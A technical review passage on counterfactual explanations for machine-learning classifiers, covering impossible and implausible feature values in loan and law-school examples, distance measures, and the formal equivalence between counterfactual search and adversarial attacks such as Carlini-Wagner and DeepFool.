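# Counterfactual explanations that cannot be acted on: impossible feature values, adversarial inputs and remedies

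## What a counterfactual explanation promises a refused applicant

A counterfactual explanation states how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give another output. The standard example is a loan. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, imagine a bank that refuses a customer because she earns £30,000 a year and tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. The altered input, here the same customer with the higher income, is the counterfactual.

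Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactual explanations to help a person understand the reasons for a decision, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what would have to change for a better result next time. They wrote with European data-protection law in mind, and part of the appeal was that a bank could offer such an explanation without disclosing or explaining the internal workings of its model, which may contain millions of interacting variables.

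The sentence about £45,000 seems to meet all three aims. Whether it does depends on facts about the customer and about lending, and someone could generate the sentence without knowing any of them.

### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as "approve" and "refuse". Its inputs are features, the recorded facts about a case. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of the field, gives the example of Alice, who applies for a mortgage at a bank whose classifier uses her income, credit score, education and age. Many classifiers turn the list of feature values, *x*, into a score *s*(*x*), then compare the score with a threshold *t*. The bank approves if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. Ideally the score is a probability, such as the probability that an applicant with these features will repay.

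Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as her income in thousands of pounds minus five times her number of open loans, and refuses anyone who scores below 35. An applicant with an income of £30,000 and two open loans scores 20, so she is refused. On a chart of income against open loans, the points that score exactly 35 form a straight line. This line is the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other. The applicant would reach it by raising her income to £45,000 while keeping both loans, or by reducing her loans to minus one while keeping the same income. Both changes satisfy the formula, although nobody can have minus one loan.

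Many sets of values would lead to approval, and Wachter and colleagues hold that an ideal counterfactual changes the applicant's values as little as possible. Any method that follows them therefore needs a distance, a number for how large a change is. They leave open which distance is right, and they suggest giving people several counterfactuals where one might not help. Verma and colleagues point out that the advice holds only if the bank still uses the same classifier when Alice comes back.

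### From possible worlds to recourse

The demand for the smallest change comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis analysed sentences of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened". Roughly, such a sentence is true if B holds in the worlds most like ours in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues combined this idea of the "closest possible world" with the idea that a fact explains someone's belief if the person would not hold that belief were the fact different. They then replaced the belief with a classifier's output.

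In machine learning, *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, by Martens and Provost, had already explained a document's classification with a minimal set of words whose removal would change it. For one web page that a classifier had labelled as adult content, the set held six words, including "welcome", which looked odd until the researchers recalled that some adult sites greet visitors with a notice about age. A word is either in a document or not, so this method never proposes half a word. Wachter and colleagues wanted a method that also covers continuous quantities such as height or income, but a method that treats every feature as continuous can propose fractional values for features that don't allow them.

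*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing features she can act on. Under the same classifier, an applicant can have recourse when the approval threshold is 50% but none when it is raised to 80%. A counterfactual that names a feature she cannot change does not prove that she lacks recourse, because the search may have missed another route.

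In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) distinguish explanation from recourse. An explanation tells the applicant what profile would have led to the loan. Recourse also requires telling her what actions would have given her that profile. Both take the goal for granted, and *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) objects that research on recourse usually starts too late, after an institution has already fixed credit or admission as the goal.

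Counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs close to real ones that the model gets wrong. Attackers usually find them by deliberate search. For example, changes too slight for a human eye to notice can make an image classifier put a photograph in an entirely different class. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest such change "a counterfactual by a different name", though researchers dispute how far the likeness goes. They also warn that the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as it is for it to be close to the original input.

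### Valid, possible, plausible, actionable

"Possible" in that warning covers several requirements. A counterfactual is *valid* if the model gives it the desired output. It has *possible* values if every feature can take the value assigned to it. For example, an applicant's number of loans must be a whole number, zero or more. A counterfactual is *plausible* if it resembles real cases, both in each value and in how the values combine. Researchers often picture real cases as a thin sheet, called the data manifold, inside the far larger space of all conceivable inputs. A plausible counterfactual lies on or near that sheet. A counterfactual is *actionable* if the applicant could bring it about from her current situation.

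The earlier applicant, with £30,000 and two open loans, is 30 years old, has held her job for three years and has one credit card. Suppose a more elaborate classifier, which uses all these features, approves each of the following altered files.

| Change to her file | Valid | Possible | Plausible | Actionable | Makes repayment likelier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open loans: 2 → −1 | yes | no | no | no | – |
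| Years in current job: 3 → 25, still aged 30 | yes | yes | no | no | – |
| Age: 30 → 25 | yes | yes | yes | no | – |
| Credit cards: 1 → 4, the new ones unused | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Income: £30,000 → £45,000, through a promotion on offer | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The properties differ most in what is needed to check them. Anyone who can run the model can test validity, and anyone with a list of permitted values can check whether a value is possible. Checking plausibility requires data about other applicants. To judge whether a change is actionable, the lender has to know something about this applicant, and to judge whether it makes repayment more likely, the lender has to know what causes people to repay.

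Actionable changes do not always lead to plausible files, although they do in the table. Karimi and colleagues note that a person may take steps that are open to her and end up in a state so unusual that the model cannot classify it with confidence.

### Four ways to fail a borrower

The crudest failure is a counterfactual that contains an impossible value. This happened in the first experiments of Wachter and colleagues, who trained a small neural network to predict law students' grades from race, an entrance exam and earlier marks. Race could only be 0 or 1, but in the four examples they print from their first run, the search returned −0.65, 2.02, 0.49 and 0.53. Ustun and colleagues give a similar example from credit, in which an applicant would have to go from five credit cards to half a card. An applicant cannot act on such an explanation, and it does little to help her understand the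 decision.

A counterfactual can also combine values that are each possible into a profile that no applicant has ever had. This failure is harder to spot because no single value looks wrong, and it can hurt a borrower who follows the advice. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, argue that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially close to the decision boundary, which is where a search for the smallest change ends. A borrower who reaches such a point gets her loan, since the counterfactual is valid, but that approval is weak evidence that she can repay, and she runs a high risk of default.

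A third kind of counterfactual describes a realistic person whom this applicant cannot become. Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East who is unable to get an American visa for a conference. Students with the same field and record but another birthplace do get visas, so the counterfactual is plausible, but it is useless to him because birthplace is immutable, meaning that he cannot change it. Other features can change in only one direction; people gain doctorates but do not lose them. A credit score can change, but only as a result of something else, such as regular debt payments.

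A suggested change can resemble real cases and still be impossible for the applicant to make. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, consider the advice to gain a master's degree without growing older. Many people of the applicant's age hold the degree, so the altered file looks ordinary in the data, but she would need years to earn it. Personal circumstances also limit which changes an applicant can make. Poyiadzi and colleagues mention a low-skilled mortgage applicant who is told to double his salary, and Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, warn against assuming that everyone can raise their income or ask for a smaller loan.

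The last failure is a change that the applicant can make but that affects only the model's prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, a change in the prediction, from improvement, a change in the real outcome. It gives the example of a hospital that admits visitors according to a prediction of whether they have Covid. Cough drops can change the prediction by suppressing a symptom, but they don't treat the infection. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from lending, in which a borrower opens dummy credit card accounts that raise her credit score but don't improve her ability to repay.

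König and colleagues argue that advice to game the model, by making a change that wins approval without making repayment more likely, fails the borrower even though the borrower gets the money. If the lender guarantees approval to anyone who makes such a change, it commits itself to misclassifying people. If it gives no guarantee, applicants may put effort into the change and still be refused, because the lender has replaced the model in the meantime. Avasarala and colleagues expect this to happen, since gaming makes the predictions less accurate and the lender then retrains the model, so the old advice stops working. König and colleagues do allow that gaming may be justified when the model does something morally questionable.

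How much a failure matters depends on which of the three aims the applicant is pursuing. The student with the wrong birthplace cannot use his counterfactual as advice, but it may be his best ground for a complaint. König and colleagues treat contesting a decision and obtaining recourse as separate goals. To contest a decision, a person needs a *faithful* counterfactual, one that reflects what the model has learned, whether or not that matches the world. Advice for the next application must also match the world, which a search that uses only the model cannot check.

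### The word "feasible"

Many papers use "feasible" to cover several of these requirements, but they disagree about which ones. Ustun and colleagues call a change feasible if it belongs to the action set, the changes that the user of a method allows a given person to make. Karimi and colleagues likewise treat "feasible" and "actionable" as synonyms. Poyiadzi and colleagues call a counterfactual feasible if a chain of small steps through well-populated data connects the applicant to it. Mahajan and colleagues call a counterfactual globally feasible if it is valid, keeps each input within its range (which rules out an age of 300) and obeys the causal relations between features. They add local feasibility for constraints particular to one person, such as a family that ties her to a city. *A Series of Unfortunate Counterfactual Events* (2020) uses "feasible" in the causal sense and adds actionability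 as a further test of whether anyone could carry out the change in practice.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2021) lists the lack of a common vocabulary among the obstacles to using counterfactuals in industry. Papers from 2026 still define "feasible" differently. Budde and colleagues reserve the word for actions that a person can realistically carry out. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) combines actionability with causal rules and explicitly leaves out plausibility. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) includes validity, rules from domain experts, causal rules and the range of the inputs in one definition.

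The differences between "possible", "plausible" and "actionable" matter when researchers report results. In the simplest version of Markou and colleagues' method, the experts' rule is that age must not fall, and a counterfactual can satisfy that rule while requiring a change the applicant could never make. From here on, this report uses the three terms for separate claims and uses "feasible" only in the sense of a named paper.

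## How the search for the nearest counterfactual returns impossible values

The search method of Wachter and colleagues scores an altered input only on whether the model gives it the desired output and how far it lies from the original. It does not check whether the altered values are possible, plausible or actionable. Most later methods start from the same calculation and change or add terms, according to *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023), whose software package uses the original version as its baseline. Researchers also still run the original method unchanged. For example, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 14 methods in its benchmark.

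### The objective and the loop

To find a counterfactual *x*′ for an input *x*, Wachter and colleagues minimise the sum

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's output for the altered input, *y*′ is the output the applicant wants, and *d* is the distance between the original and altered inputs. The first term grows as the output moves away from the target, and the second grows as the altered input moves away from the original. The positive number λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. When λ is small, the lowest sum comes from leaving the input almost unchanged and missing the target. When λ is large, even a slight miss adds more to the sum than a big change to the input.

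A developer trains a neural network by adjusting its weights until its errors on a fixed set of cases are small. The counterfactual search instead keeps the weights fixed and changes the case. Wachter and colleagues found that any optimiser able to train the model could also run the search.

1. Give *x*′ random starting values.
2. Work out the gradient of the sum, which shows for each feature how quickly the sum rises as that feature increases. Move every feature a small step in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeat until the sum stops falling.
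3. Compare *f*(*x*′) with *y*′. If they are still too far apart, raise λ and return to step 2.
4. When they are close enough, stop. Run the search again from other random values and keep the best result.

Step 2 works only if every feature can change by any small amount. A count of loans can therefore go from 2 to 1.97 to 1.4, and it can even become negative.

The choice of target also affects the result. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a squared penalty pulls the output all the way to *y*′. If a lender sets *y*′ to a probability of 1 when the applicant needs only 0.5, the search returns a larger change than necessary. They instead use a penalty that falls to zero once the output clears the threshold by a margin.

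The random starts guard against local minima, points where every small step increases the sum although a lower sum exists elsewhere. Searches do get stuck in them. Leofante, Neider and Yalçıner (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs*, deleted some of the values in four datasets, filled the gaps with estimates and ran ten methods on the results. Nine methods returned a valid counterfactual every time, but the search of Wachter and colleagues did so in only 84.6% of cases on average. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, explains that a very large λ causes a different problem by turning the sum into a deep, narrow valley along the decision boundary, where optimisers become unstable.

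In both cases the optimiser fails to reach the minimum. Impossible values have a different cause, since they can appear even at the minimum. A model simple enough to solve by hand shows this.

### The exact answer for a linear score

Suppose the model's output is a linear score, *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x* + *b*. The expression *w*·*x* means that each feature's value is multiplied by a weight and the results are added up; *b* is a constant. Write δ for the change *x*′ − *x*, and *m* for the gap *y*′ − *f*(*x*) between the target and the applicant's present score. A change of δ moves the score by *w*·δ. With the squared Euclidean distance, ‖δ‖², which is the sum of the squared changes, the objective becomes

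λ(*w*·δ − *m*)² + ‖δ‖².

At the minimum the gradient is zero, so 2λ(*w*·δ − *m*)*w* + 2δ = 0, which rearranges to δ = λ(*m* − *w*·δ)*w*. The part in front of *w* is a single number, so the change must be some multiple *c* of the weights. Substituting δ = *cw* gives *c* = λ(*m* − *c*‖*w*‖²), and solving for *c* gives

δ = λ*m* *w* / (1 + λ‖*w*‖²).

As λ grows, this tends to *m* *w*/‖*w*‖². In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) derive an equivalent formula with λ on the distance term instead, and use it to compare the method with algorithms that attack classifiers. *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) reaches the same limit by looking directly for the closest point on the decision boundary.

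The formula changes every feature in proportion to its weight. The applicant's own values affect the change only through the gap *m*, so two applicants with the same score get the same change, even if one has five late payments on file and the other has none. A better optimiser cannot help because, as Russell notes, the objective for a linear classifier has only one minimum, and every random start leads to it.

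### A refused applicant, worked in full

A lender scores applicants on four features. One applicant earns £30,000, has two open loans, is 40 years old and has never paid late. Because the features have different units, the lender standardises them by measuring each in standard deviations, which show how widely applicants vary. One standard deviation is £20,000 of income, 1.2 loans, 12 years of age or 2 late payments.

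On the standardised features, the weights are 0.5 for income, −0.5 for open loans, 0.1 for age and −0.7 for late payments. The applicant scores −1 and the lender approves anyone who scores 0 or more, so *m* = 1. The squared weights are 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.49, which add up to ‖*w*‖² = 1. Because *m* and ‖*w*‖² are both 1, the limiting change is *w*, and each feature moves by its weight in standard deviations.

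| Feature | Now | Change in standard deviations | Change in its own units | Counterfactual | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | +0.5 | +£10,000 | £40,000 | 0.25 |
| Open loans | 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| Age | 40 | +0.1 | +1.2 | 41.2 | 0.01 |
| Late payments | 0 | −0.7 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.49 |

The loop approaches this answer as λ rises. At λ = 1 the applicant gets half of each change and scores −0.5. At λ = 10 she scores about −0.09, and at λ = 100 about −0.01. Her number of late payments is below zero at every stage.

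The finished counterfactual is valid, since it scores 0, but it has 1.4 open loans and −1.4 late payments, and it makes her 14 months older. Almost half of the gain in score comes from the negative late payments, so if the lender resets that value to zero, her score drops to −0.49 and she is refused again.

In this model, one fewer late payment adds 0.35 to the score. That rate describes the difference between real applicants with five late payments and those with four, but the formula also applies it between zero and minus one, where there are no applicants. Late payments also have the largest weight, so the search changes them more than any other feature.

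Using a different distance measure does not solve the problem. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, reports that researchers have most often explored the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. L1 is attractive because it tends to change only a few features, a property called sparsity, and most people find one or two changes easier to follow than small changes to every feature.

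The L1 distance is smallest when the whole change goes into the feature that adds most to the score per standard deviation. For this applicant that feature is late payments, where raising the score by 1 takes 1/0.7 = 1.43 standard deviations, or 2.86 late payments. Changing income alone would take two standard deviations, or £40,000. The L1 answer therefore leaves her income, loans and age unchanged and returns minus 2.86 late payments. The only change in this sparse answer is impossible, whereas the Euclidean answer included a rise in income that she could try to achieve.

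The survey also describes the L∞ distance, which counts only the largest single change. Minimising it changes all four features by the same 0.56 standard deviations, giving an income of about £41,100, 1.33 loans, an age of 46.7 and minus 1.11 late payments. The L0 distance counts how many features change, however large the changes are. Both an income of £70,000 and an age of 160 have the same L0 distance, because either change alone would get her the loan.

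### Three features and a small network

Wachter and colleagues got impossible values of race when they searched for counterfactuals for a law-school network with only three input features and two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. The network predicted first-year grades on a scale where 0 is average, and the researchers asked what would have to change for each student's predicted score to be 0. For students with above-average predictions, this meant finding changes that would lower their score.

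The table shows the four students from the first version of the paper. For each feature, it gives the actual value and the results of three searches.

| Feature | Version | First student | Second student | Third student | Fourth student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | Actual file | −0.19 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Race | Actual file | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Plain search | −0.65 | 2.02 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
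| Race | Race restricted to 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Distance rescaled by standard deviation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exam score | Actual file | 30.5 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Exam score | Plain search | 30.7 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| Exam score | Race restricted to 0 or 1 | 31.2 | 38.2 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| Exam score | Distance rescaled by standard deviation | 33.0 | 32.4 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Grade average | Actual file | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
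| Grade average | Plain search | 3.7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Grade average | Race restricted to 0 or 1 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Grade average | Distance rescaled by standard deviation | 3.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

Russell explains that in these data 1 stands for a student who identified as black and 0 for everyone else, and that models trained on them typically predict below-average results for black students. This is why the search lowered race below 0 for the first student, who needed a higher prediction, and raised it for the other three, who needed lower ones, in one case to 2.02. The search had found a real dependence in the model, but the race values it returned don't correspond to any student.

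Wachter and colleagues then restricted race to its two real values by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and keeping the closer result. Race now stayed at 0 for all four students, so changes in the grade average had to replace the earlier changes in race. The first student's average went from 3.3 to 4.4, although the usual American scale stops at 4.0, and the second student's fell from 3.9 to 1.2. The restriction also removed the only sign in these explanations that race affected the predictions.

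This network had only three features, and the loan example used a plain weighted sum of four. Impossible values appear even in models this small because the objective contains no information about what the features mean. The optimiser treats race, exam score and grade average as numbers that can each go up or down.

The plain search can do well when every feature is continuous. Furman and colleagues tested it on regression tasks with purely numerical features, where the model predicts a quantity such as the strength of concrete. Its counterfactuals resembled the data more closely than those from the only other method compared, and it was nearly nine times as fast. For classification tasks, they warn that its counterfactuals are close to the original but may lie where there are few real cases.

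### What rescaling repaired

Wachter and colleagues attributed the unrealistic grade averages to their use of Euclidean distance in raw units, which tends to spread small changes evenly over all the features. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a one-point change adds the same distance for either but is a far bigger change in the grade average. The loan example has the same problem without standardisation, because a change of one pound counts as much as a change of one loan. The suggested change becomes 1.41 fewer loans, 1.18 fewer late payments and less than a hundredth of a penny in extra income.

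Dividing each change by the feature's standard deviation corrected this. The first student's grade average stayed at 3.3 and the exam score rose from 30.5 to 33.0, both of which are possible. Race also settled at 0.0, mainly because black students were rare in the data rather than because race is a category. According to Russell, only 6% of the students identified as black. That gives race a standard deviation of about 0.24, so a full change from 0 to 1 counts as more than four standard deviations.

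The same rescaling failed in a later version of the paper. Wachter and colleagues repeated the experiment with five students, two of them black, and the counterfactuals gave race values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4.

### What the weighted L1 distance repaired

Wachter and colleagues eventually recommended the L1 distance, with each change divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). The MAD is the median of all the cases' distances from the feature's median. A few extreme incomes can inflate a standard deviation but barely affect the MAD. The scaled L1 distance is still used, for example as one of the distances in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025).

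With this distance, the search left all five students' grade averages unchanged and mostly changed their exam scores. It still returned a fractional value for race, 0.1 or 0.2, for four of the five. When Wachter and colleagues also restricted race to 0 or 1, the counterfactuals for the two black students reached an average predicted score by raising the exam score and changing race to white. Those values are possible, but the students cannot change their race.

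The MAD also fails for features with only two values. Russell points out that it is always zero for them, because more than half of the cases sit exactly on the median. Dividing by it would make the distance for any change infinitely large. Both he and *Principled Diverse Counterfactuals in Multilinear Models* (2022) recommend the standard deviation for such features. The MAD is zero for some counts too, such as late payments when more than half of a lender's applicants have never paid late.

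A more basic limitation is that all these scales measure how much people differ from one another, not how hard it is for one person to change. One example is in *Advanced options to customize Counterfactual Explanations*, a documentation page for DiCE, the software that accompanies the paper by Mothilal and colleagues. There, the MAD weights for a set of census data make working hours about three times as hard to change as age. The page says this may sound odd, since nobody can change their age, but that ages vary more than working hours do. When age and hours were given equal weights, most of their values in the resulting counterfactuals went to the ends of their ranges, 17 to 90 years and 1 to 99 hours a week.

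Distance is even harder to define for categories, since there is no obvious distance between renting a home and owning one. Mothilal and colleagues count any change of category as 1. *ReasonX* (2026) does the same, and scales numerical features so that the largest possible change in each is also 1. Getting a new degree therefore counts the same as getting a new job title. Mothilal and colleagues acknowledge that a degree is hard to obtain, no matter how common it is in the data.

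### What capping repaired

Researchers who study adversarial examples usually cap each value to keep it within a sensible range. Wachter and colleagues observe that a cap between 0 and 1 would have ruled out the race values of −0.65 and 2.02 but would have allowed 0.49 and 0.53. In a second experiment, on a network that predicts the risk of diabetes, they capped every value to the range in the training data. Together with the L1 distance, this gave short statements with values that a patient could have. One woman, for instance, would have had a risk score of 0.51 if her insulin level two hours after a glucose test had been 154.3. The statement does not include a way for her to reach that level.

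In the loan example, if late payments cannot fall below zero, the whole gain must come from the other features. With the standardised Euclidean distance, the nearest counterfactual then has an income of about £49,600, 0.82 open loans and an age of 42.4. The increase in income is nearly double what it was without the constraint, and the number of loans is still a fraction.

Rounding the fraction can change the decision. One loan and an age of 42 give a score of about −0.08, so the lender would refuse her. *Counterfactual Explanations for Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) reports the same problem with categories. Models usually store a category as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the option that applies. A continuous search can return 0.6 for "rents" and 0.4 for "owns", and the usual remedy is to pick the larger number. In the paper's experiments, the rounded result was sometimes much further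 from the original than necessary, and sometimes the model no longer gave it the desired output.

Wachter and colleagues avoided rounding race by fixing its value in advance and repeating the search for each value. This takes only two runs for one feature with two values, but it soon becomes unmanageable with more. Russell estimated that it would take about four million runs for a credit dataset with 23 features from FICO, an American credit-scoring company. He instead wrote the permitted values into the optimisation problem as constraints. Such a constraint would give the loan applicant a whole number of loans, but the search could still make her older, because 42 is a possible age.

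## Why the same search produces attacks on classifiers

Minimising the counterfactual objective gives a small change to the input that moves a model's output to a chosen value. Someone who wants to fool the model needs the same thing, and nothing in the objective is specific to loans or explanation. Browne and Swift (2020) point out in *Semantics and explanation* that researchers had been computing such changes to image classifiers' inputs since 2014, calling them adversarial examples. For the refused applicant who has never paid late, the formulas behind two well-known attacks give exactly the file that the counterfactual search returned, including the impossible value of minus 1.4 late payments.

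### Three objectives side by side

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built their attacks to test a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Theirs succeeded on every image. Given an input *x* and a class that the attacker wants, the version that uses Euclidean distance minimises

‖*x*′ − *x*‖² + *c* ℓ(*x*′).

The penalty ℓ is the amount by which the network's score for the strongest rival class exceeds its score for the wanted class. It falls to zero once the wanted class is ahead, by a margin if the attacker sets one. The number *c* is the weight on this penalty. According to *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library that includes the attack, the aim is to find the smallest *c* that brings the penalty to zero. For a lender that approves any score *f* of zero or more,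 the penalty is max(0, −2*f*(*x*′)).

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed *DeepFool* to measure how robust a classifier is by computing small changes that alter its decision. DeepFool searches for the smallest change δ for which *f*(*x* + δ) has the opposite sign to *f*(*x*), without using a penalty or a weight. When the score is linear, this change moves *x* to the decision boundary at a right angle. For a neural network, DeepFool replaces the network with a linear approximation around the current point, moves to the approximation's boundary, and repeats until the class changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes DeepFool as a very effective attack that is not guaranteed to find the smallest change.

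| | Counterfactual search | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held fixed | The model | The model | The model |
| Altered | The input | The input | The input |
| Distance term | *d*(*x*, *x*′) | ‖*x*′ − *x*‖² | ‖δ‖ |
| Pressure towards the target | λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² | *c* max(0, −2*f*(*x*′)) | The sign of *f* must change |
| Choice of weight | Raise λ until the output is close enough | Find the smallest *c* that succeeds | No weight |
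| Limits on values | None | Between 0 and 1 | None |

The methods differ mainly in how they penalise the output. The squared penalty rises again if the output goes past *y*′, whereas Carlini and Wagner's stays at zero once the wanted class has the highest score. Mothilal and colleagues use the same kind of one-sided penalty to generate counterfactuals, so the choice of penalty doesn't distinguish explanations from attacks.

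Carlini and Wagner also keep every value between 0 and 1, so their attack restricts values more tightly than the plain counterfactual search does.

### Where the answers coincide

Pawelczyk and colleagues compared the three methods for a linear score, or for a more complicated model in a region where a linear score approximates it well. If μ stands for their weight on the distance, which equals 1/λ, the changes are

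- *m* *w* / (μ + ‖*w*‖²) for the counterfactual search,
- *c* *w* for Carlini and Wagner's attack,
- −*f*(*x*) *w* / ‖*w*‖² for DeepFool.

All three methods change the input by a multiple of the model's weights *w*, so they move it along the same line and can differ only in how far they move it. If the target score is 0, then *m* equals −*f*(*x*), and the counterfactual search approaches DeepFool's answer as μ shrinks towards zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same answer when *c* = *m*/‖*w*‖², which is the smallest *c* that gets the input to the boundary and the one the attack searches for. A larger *c* makes no difference, because the penalty is already zero at the boundary and going further only adds distance.

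For the refused applicant, *m* and ‖*w*‖² are both 1, so with *c* = 1 the attack returns the same file as the counterfactual search, and DeepFool reaches it in one step. The derivation leaves out Carlini and Wagner's limits on values. With the same distance and late payments limited to zero or more, their attack would return the capped counterfactual instead.

The formulas also explain why the methods agree more closely near the boundary. When *c* has the value above and the target is 0, the distance between the counterfactual and either adversarial input is

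μ*m* / (‖*w*‖(μ + ‖*w*‖²)).

This distance is proportional to *m*, the applicant's shortfall. At μ = 0.1, the two answers are 0.09 standard deviations apart for the applicant with a shortfall of 1, and 0.018 apart for someone with a shortfall of 0.2.

The theorems state upper limits on the gap, and these can be very loose. At μ = 0.1, the limit for this applicant is 9, a hundred times the true gap. At μ = 0.01, the limit grows to 99 while the true gap falls to about 0.01. The limits are loose because they allow for movement at right angles to *w*, and neither method moves in that direction. The evidence that the methods coincide therefore comes from the exact formulas rather than the limits.

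### An error in the first version

In the 2021 preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a different condition for exact agreement. They derived an "optimal" weight, μ = ‖*w*‖²/(‖*w*‖² − 1), and wrongly claimed that it makes the counterfactual reach the target score exactly. The change *m* *w*/(μ + ‖*w*‖²) raises the score by *m*‖*w*‖²/(μ + ‖*w*‖²), which is less than *m* for every positive μ. If ‖*w*‖² is 2, for example, the "optimal" weight is also 2, and the counterfactual covers only half of the shortfall. For the applicant above, whose ‖*w*‖² is 1, the formula divides by zero. When ‖*w*‖² is below 1, the weight is negative, which would reward distance instead of penalising it. Pawelczyk and colleagues mention the negative values but keep the formula.

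The error arose because Pawelczyk and colleagues dropped a factor of 1/μ when they inverted a matrix. In the version for AISTATS 2022, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, they restored the factor and replaced the "optimal" weight with the condition that μ tends to zero. The text still mistakenly describes raising the weight until the counterfactual reaches the target, when a weight on the distance has to be lowered.

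The equivalence still holds after the correction, but only in the limit as μ approaches 0. At μ = 0 itself, the distance disappears from the objective, so every point on the boundary is equally good.

### Agreement on real data

Neural networks are not linear, so the formulas cannot show how similar the outputs are in practice. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this on three datasets. Adult contains 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS contains 10,000 criminal defendants, and the model predicts whether to release them on bail. German Credit contains 1,000 credit applications. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, whose underlying score is linear, and a small neural network. They then used counterfactual methods and attacks, all with Euclidean distance, to turn unfavourable predictions into favourable ones.

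One measure was how often a counterfactual and an adversarial input matched. The researchers divided the Euclidean distance between the two inputs by the square root of the number of features, and counted a match if the result was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1. All the data lay between 0 and 1, so these thresholds correspond to a typical difference of 2%, 5% or 10% of a feature's range. The search of Wachter and colleagues matched the two attacks more often, and at stricter thresholds, than it matched an attack of another type. However, a match can hide a large difference in one feature. With 25 features and a threshold of 0.1, two inputs match even if one feature differs by almost half its range, as long as the others are identical.

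The other measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods rank the features in the same order by how they change them, and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. The table gives the average correlation between the changes made by the counterfactual search and those made by three attacks. The last attack searches through a generative model, which is trained to produce realistic data.

| Data | Model | Carlini and Wagner's attack | DeepFool | Attack through a generative model |
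|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Logistic regression | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Adult | Logistic regression | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Adult | Neural network | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| German Credit | Logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.44 |
| German Credit | Neural network | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.71 |

A counterfactual method that also searches through a generative model had correlations of 0.90 to 1.00 with the generative attack, but 0.52 to 0.86 with the other two attacks. Each counterfactual method therefore correlated most strongly with the attacks that search the same way.

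The correlations for logistic regression are lower than the theory predicts. If both changes are multiples of the same weights, the order of the features must be identical, so the correlation must be exactly 1, but the averages range from 0.88 to 0.95. The difference must come from something the formulas leave out, perhaps the limits on values or the route the optimiser takes before it stops.

Pawelczyk and colleagues treated every feature in their experiments as changeable, including age, race and gender, so that the comparison with attacks would be fair. They note that a developer can exclude immutable features by calculating the gradient only for the others. The formulas still apply if the attack has the same restriction. Suppose the applicant's age and late payments must stay as they are. The counterfactual search and a DeepFool with the same restriction would both give her an income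 of £50,000 and 0.8 open loans, whereas an unrestricted DeepFool would still change her late payments to minus 1.4. The high correlations in the table therefore don't apply to a comparison between a restricted counterfactual method and an unrestricted attack.

The experiments also did not test whether the favourable predictions were wrong, so they show only that the methods produce similar files.

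### Distance, possibility and meaning

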